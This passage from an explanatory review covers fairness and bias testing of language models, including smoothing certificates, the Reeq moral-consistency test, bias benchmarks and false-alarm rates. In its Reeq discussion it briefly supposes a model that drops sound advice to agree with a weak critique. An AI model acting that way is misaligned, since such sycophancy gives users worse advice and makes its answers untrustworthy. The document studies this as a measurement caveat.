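Smoothing did move the scores closer together. Eaton and colleagues also measured the average distance between the model's outputs for pairs such as "this man feels happy" and "this woman feels happy", and for the standard model it fell from 0.089 to 0.037. As in the worked examples, pairs with more similar scores didn't always get the same label.

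Smoothing is unlikely to explain the gain in accuracy. Eaton and colleagues suggest that an average over slightly different sentences is less likely to be wrong than a single prediction. But averaging can change a label only where there is a violation, and the standard model had 63 violations in about 19,000 training tweets, or at most one tweet in 300. Raising accuracy by 4.5 points means correcting at least one tweet in 22. Violations may be more common in the validation tweets, which the model hadn't seen in training, but they would have to be about 14 times as common to account for the gain. The mismatch is larger for Sent-Debias, which had 18 violations and gained 7.4 points. Differences between training runs, or in how the students calculated the scores, seem more likely causes.

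### Two other routes to a guarantee

*Individual Fairness Revisited* (Yeom and Fredrikson, 2020) applies smoothing to people described by numbers, such as age or hours worked. The method adds random noise to a person's features many times and records how often the model gives each answer. The resulting probabilities differ between two people by at most the distance between them, under a measure that weights each feature by how much it should matter. The noise follows the same distribution around every input, so the guarantee holds for any two people, even if they apply separately. This avoids mismatched mutation sets. However, the method relies on numerical distances, and Ma and colleagues note that the size of a change to a sentence cannot be measured in practice.

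Yeom and Fredrikson did measure accuracy. On four datasets, neural networks smoothed with Gaussian (bell-curve) noise roughly matched or beat logistic regression. On one task, detecting epileptic seizures from brain readings, the original network was 96.6% accurate, and smoothing lowered accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points under two of the three distance measures. Each prediction required 100,000 queries. Their fairness guarantee applies to the probabilities, and they state that it is incompatible with choosing the top label. The 2020 certificate has the same limitation.

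Certified word-substitution training protects the label itself, but the developer must be able to retrain the model. In its best-known form, interval bound propagation, the developer lists the allowed replacements for each word, and training reduces an upper limit on the model's error across all combinations of them. In *Does Robustness Improve Fairness?*, Pruksachatkun, Gupta and colleagues (2021) tested whether training against synonym swaps, designed to resist attacks, also makes classifiers fairer.

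On a dataset of online comments, they measured unfairness by adding up how far the error rates for detecting toxic language in comments mentioning each gender or sexual orientation were from the overall rates. The training cut this total from 0.508 to 0.184. The model's ability to rank toxic comments above harmless ones fell from 0.957 to 0.913, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Adding gendered pairs such as "he" and "she" to the allowed replacements raised the unfairness total to 0.237, possibly because the pairs did not help with sexual orientation or non-binary gender. On a second task, predicting occupations from biographies, the gap in correct predictions between men and women was 0.131 for the ordinary model, 0.127 after training without the pairs, and 0.104 after training with them. Both results concern group fairness, not individual fairness.

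## The same approach applied to large language models

MT-NLP can check its relation by comparing two labels, because a sentiment classifier outputs one label from a short fixed list. A large language model (LLM), the type of system behind ChatGPT, writes free text. If a male nurse and a female nurse each ask an LLM how to get promoted, the two answers will differ in wording even if the advice is equally good. The tester needs a way to judge whether the answers are equivalent, and that judgment can be wrong.

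### Comparing answers that vary

Some testers turn each answer into a vector and treat two answers as equivalent if their vectors are similar enough. Others classify the tone of each answer, or use another LLM to compare the answers. These methods usually rely on language models too, so they can misinterpret an answer or have the same bias that is being tested for.

*Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 93 studies, describes a second difficulty. An LLM usually picks its words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Differences in software and hardware can cause some variation even when the model always picks the most probable word.

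This can produce violations even when the model is unbiased. Suppose a model recommends approving a loan 80% of the time, whatever the applicant's gender. Two separate runs will disagree 32% of the time (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8), so a test that runs each version once will report a violation for about a third of the pairs. Running each version many times and comparing the approval rates would avoid this. Another solution, which *Compared to What?* mentions among recent work, is to use the same random draws for both versions, so that chance can't cause a difference.

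### The authors' own successor

Pingchuan Ma and Shuai Wang, who wrote the 2020 paper with Liu, later built a test for the moral advice that LLMs give. *Oops, Did I Just Say That?* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2023) tested seven models, including ChatGPT and GPT-4, on realistic moral scenarios. Deciding whether advice is unethical often takes human expertise, so the test instead has the model make a suggestion, receive a critique and reflect on it, a process that software can check automatically. The paper reported 109,824 unethical suggestions.

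"Unethical" is a stronger claim than this kind of test supports. If a model's reflection contradicts its first suggestion, that doesn't show which one is worse. The revised version, *Reeq*, appeared in the January 2026 issue of *ACM Transactions on Software Engineering and Methodology* and tests for inconsistency instead.

Reeq takes its name and method from reflective equilibrium, an idea of the philosopher John Rawls. A person starts with moral judgements made under conditions suited to careful thought, considers general principles that might fit them, and revises both until they agree (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Reflective Equilibrium*). In Reeq, a second LLM critiques the tested model's answer, and the tested model reviews its answer and may change it. The cycle repeats until the answer stops changing.

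An average of 81.22% of cases were inconsistent across 20,000 moral situations and eight models. Reeq can also run while a model is answering a user, and it refined 80.1% of the suggestions from commercial models when used this way.

The 81.22% is hard to interpret without a control. A model that tends to agree with whoever spoke last may abandon a sound suggestion in response to even a weak critique. Testers could measure this by giving models poor critiques of good advice. The test could also err in the opposite direction by passing a model that stubbornly defends bad advice.

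The table compares Reeq with the 2020 design.

| | MT-NLP (2020) | Reeq (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| **Relation** | Changing a sensitive attribute leaves the label unchanged | Critique and reflection leave the suggestion unchanged |
| **Access to the model** | Black-box, with label scores for the mitigation | Black-box, with text answers only |
| **Repair at query time** | Average the scores over the sentence and its mutations | Have the model revise its answer |
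| **Certificate** | Smoothed scores differ by at most a factor of e^ε | None |

Both tools check a model's outputs for consistency because correct answers aren't available, then use extra queries to repair those outputs without retraining the model. But Reeq's relation doesn't depend on a sensitive attribute. If a model gave men and women different advice and kept both answers under critique, Reeq's reflection test alone would not reveal the difference.

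Researchers outside the group have also tested moral consistency. Delaflor, Delgado Solorzano and Toxtli (2025), in *Can We Trust Them?*, altered 70 ethical scenarios and sent 25,200 queries to 24 models, which works out at 15 per scenario for each model.

### Bias tests from 2025

*Bias Testing and Mitigation in Black Box LLMs using Metamorphic Relations* (Salimian, Uddin and colleagues, 2025) is closer to the 2020 paper's subject. It tests six models with 385 questions that invite a prejudiced answer, such as "Who do you think are lazier, men or women?", and rewords each question in six ways. Four rewordings add an opening sentence, one reverses the attribute (for example, "dishonest" becomes "not honest"), and one swaps the order of the groups. An unbiased model should always decline to choose between the groups.

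GPT-4o mini judged whether each answer was biased. Salimian and colleagues checked 420 of its 16,170 verdicts by hand and agreed with 96.7% of those. They asked each question three times and used the majority verdict, which reduces the effect of chance. The table gives the percentage of unbiased answers to the original questions and to two of the rewordings.

| Model | Original | Related sentence added | Groups swapped |
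|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.3% | 33.8% | 60.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 79.5% | 73.5% | 77.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 56.4% | 46.0% | 56.4% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 64.4% | 43.4% | 64.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 49.1% | 34.0% | 44.4% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 33.0% | 27.3% | 33.5% |

Adding a related sentence had the largest effect on most models, but it also changed the question the most. One added sentence was "Both men and women are portrayed as degraded." An LLM filter checked that each reworded question still asked for the same information, but a sentence like that could push a model towards a negative answer.

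Swapping the order of the two groups is the cleanest change, and it made no statistically significant difference for any model. But the analysis compares overall rates, which can hide changes in individual answers. GPT-3.5 Turbo declined to say whether tall people or skinny people were more dishonest, then chose tall people when the order was reversed. Its overall rate was 64.4% in both orders. If that question was in the test set, at least one other answer must have changed in the opposite direction.

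This test also departs from the original idea of metamorphic testing, because the judge assesses each answer separately and the right response is known in advance. The rewordings serve mainly to find harder questions.

Salimian and colleagues then used the same rewordings to fine-tune the models, which means training them further on new examples. Half of the 5,390 examples were biased questions paired with standard replies such as "I can't answer that," and the other half were ordinary factual questions. The share of unbiased answers rose from 54.7% to over 88.9%. The test questions differed from the training questions but used the same three templates, so the models may have learned to decline a familiar type of question, which wouldn't necessarily make them treat two job applicants alike.

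Oliveira, Silva and Fontão (2025), in *Fairness Testing in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, returned to sentiment analysis. Retrieval-augmented generation searches a collection of documents and adds the most relevant passages to the model's prompt. The researchers added each of 21 descriptions of a person's race, gender, sexual orientation or age to each of 100 texts, which gave 2,100 pairs. The sentiment label changed for 17.95% of pairs with Mistral 7B, 30.19% with Llama 3.2 3B and 33.00% with Llama 3.1 Nemotron 8B.

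They also tested the search step by itself. In 28.52% of pairs, the description changed how many of the four retrieved passages had a "toxic" label. They conclude that retrieval is the main source of the bias. But all three models used the same search step, and Mistral's labels changed much less often than the retrieved passages did, so the model matters as well. Testing the same models without retrieval would have separated the two effects. The document collection was also an unusual one, made up of online comments gathered for research on toxic language. Adding a word like "Black" or "gay" to a search of those comments could easily bring up abuse.

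These rates are far above the 0.36% to 0.76% that MT-NLP found in 2020, but the tests differ in too many ways for a direct comparison. Like MT-NLP's inserted adjectives, the descriptions name a group where the original text named none. The study also lacks a control with a harmless description, such as the person's favourite colour.

*GenFair* (Srinivasan and Abdel, 2025) reported even higher rates. GenFair fills 15 templates with combinations of attributes such as religion, occupation and income, varies them further, and compares the tone of the model's answers. It found violations in 73% of pairs for GPT-4 and 69% for Llama 3 70B. The rates were 54% and 51% with handwritten templates alone, and 39% and 36% with a version of ASTRAEA, the grammar-based tool.

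Srinivasan and Abdel treat a higher rate as a sign of a better test, which is true only if the violations are real. Some of their relations are doubtful. In one example, a male nurse is recognised for exceptional care and a female nurse is *not*, yet the relation requires answers with the same tone, so a sympathetic reply to the second nurse would count as bias. They report no manual check of the violations. Their paper also gives two conflicting settings for how randomly the models chose their words, so it is unclear how much of the variation was due to chance.

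### False alarms

The best evidence on how many violations are real comes from a broader study, *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025), which collected 191 metamorphic relations from 44 papers and implemented 36 of them. The study ran 561,267 tests on GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B and Hermes 2, an open model based on Mixtral. The tasks were sentiment analysis, question answering, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and identifying how two things in a text are related.

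On average, 18% of the tests ended in a violation. GPT-4 had the lowest rate at 14%, and Hermes 2 the highest at 21%. The researchers examined 967 violations by hand and judged 62% to be real faults and the rest false alarms. They sampled equally from every combination of model, task and relation, so the 62% can't be applied directly to all the violations.

Bad rewrites were the most common cause of false alarms. To misspell a word in "What is the capital of Chile?", the tool changed "capital" to "apitpul", which a reader might not recognise. Other false alarms came from the judge, which compared answers by the similarity of their vectors. In question answering, 31% of the false alarms occurred because the judge failed to match "unknown" with an answer that meant the same thing. In the task about relationships, 24% occurred because more than one answer was right. For example, Charles II was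 both the son and the successor of Charles I.

The judge caused fewer problems in sentiment analysis because the outputs are easy to compare. MT-NLP has the same advantage, but it is just as vulnerable to bad rewrites.

Repeating the tests doesn't separate real faults from false alarms. Cho and colleagues reran 99,099 violations nine more times. Including the first run, 62% failed at least six times out of ten, and 28% failed every time. They conclude that randomness is not a major concern, although 38% of the violations failed in no more than half of the runs. Real faults and false alarms were about equally persistent, with 21% of the faults and 23% of the false alarms failing all ten times. A violation can keep recurring without being real, because a bad rewrite is equally bad on every run.

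Cho and colleagues also compared the tests with human labels and found that in about 27% of cases, the relation held even though the model's original answer was wrong. They left out papers that tested only for fairness, so the rate of false alarms for gender or race swaps could be higher or lower. Even so, a fairness study that reports violations without checking a sample by hand leaves large uncertainty in its main result.

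All of these figures describe older models. The newest one in the four studies, GPT-4.1 mini, came out in April 2025.

### Repairs and guarantees for free text

The neutral layer can still work with an LLM that returns probabilities for a fixed set of labels, but free text has no scores to average. CCTEST, a 2023 tool that Shuai Wang also helped write, provides a close substitute for code completion. It changes a program in ways that shouldn't affect its meaning, collects a completion for each version, and returns the one closest to the average. As with the neutral layer, the other versions can outweigh an unusual output, but CCTEST selects an existing answer instead of calculating a new one.

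Other repair methods check one answer at a time. In *Architecting Fairness-Aware LLM Interactions* (2026), one LLM checks an answer against a list of ethical guidelines and quotes any passage that breaks them. A second LLM then rewrites the answer. The first LLM doesn't receive the user's question or anyone else's answer, so it can catch an openly sexist remark but not a difference in treatment. If a model advises a man to ask for a 10% raise and a woman to ask for 5%, each answer may look acceptable on its own.

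*COFT* (2026) reduces bias as the model generates text, by comparing altered versions of the prompt and constraining the output. It also uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses held-out examples to set a threshold with a known average error rate. On Llama 2 13B and Mistral 7B, COFT lowered measured bias by roughly 20% to 40% compared with the strongest competing method in the main test. People who can only send prompts to a commercial model and read the replies generally can't use this method.

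A statistical guarantee describes how often violations occur across many cases, whereas the 2020 certificate applies to every sentence and its set of mutations. For example, if a tester draws 1,000 independent pairs of prompts at random and finds no violations, the tester can be 95% confident that the true violation rate for prompts of that type is below 0.3%. This method works for free text and needs only black-box access. But it doesn't guarantee anything for an individual user, may not hold for other types of prompt, and depends on the judge recognising violations.

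### How much the 2020 paper influenced this work

The 2020 paper anticipated much of this research, including automated black-box tests and repairs without retraining. Reeq and GenFair both cite it, and GenFair describes it as an earlier method that relied on predefined changes. Crossref, a registry of academic publications, counted 59 citations of the paper by April 2026.

That is a modest number, and researchers could also find the same ideas in other work. CheckList, which Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues published in the same year, includes "invariance tests", which check metamorphic relations under another name. In 2018, the Equity Evaluation Corpus had already compared sentences that differed only in gender or race.

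Zheng and colleagues credit CheckList with pioneering this type of testing for language models. Their survey's 118 references include Reeq but not the 2020 paper. They excluded work on machine learning that didn't involve LLMs, which may explain the omission, though CheckList also targeted sentiment services and features prominently in the survey.

The recent bias tests also draw on other work. Salimian and colleagues took their questions from the BiasAsker dataset and adapted one of their relations from QAQA, a tool for testing question-answering software. Oliveira and colleagues took their test texts from METAL, a 2024 framework for testing LLMs by Hyun, Guo and Babar, and Cho and colleagues included METAL's relations in their study. None of these groups adopted the neutral layer or its certificate, the most original parts of the 2020 paper. The paper most clearly influenced its authors'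 later work, and other researchers would probably have developed similar tests without it.
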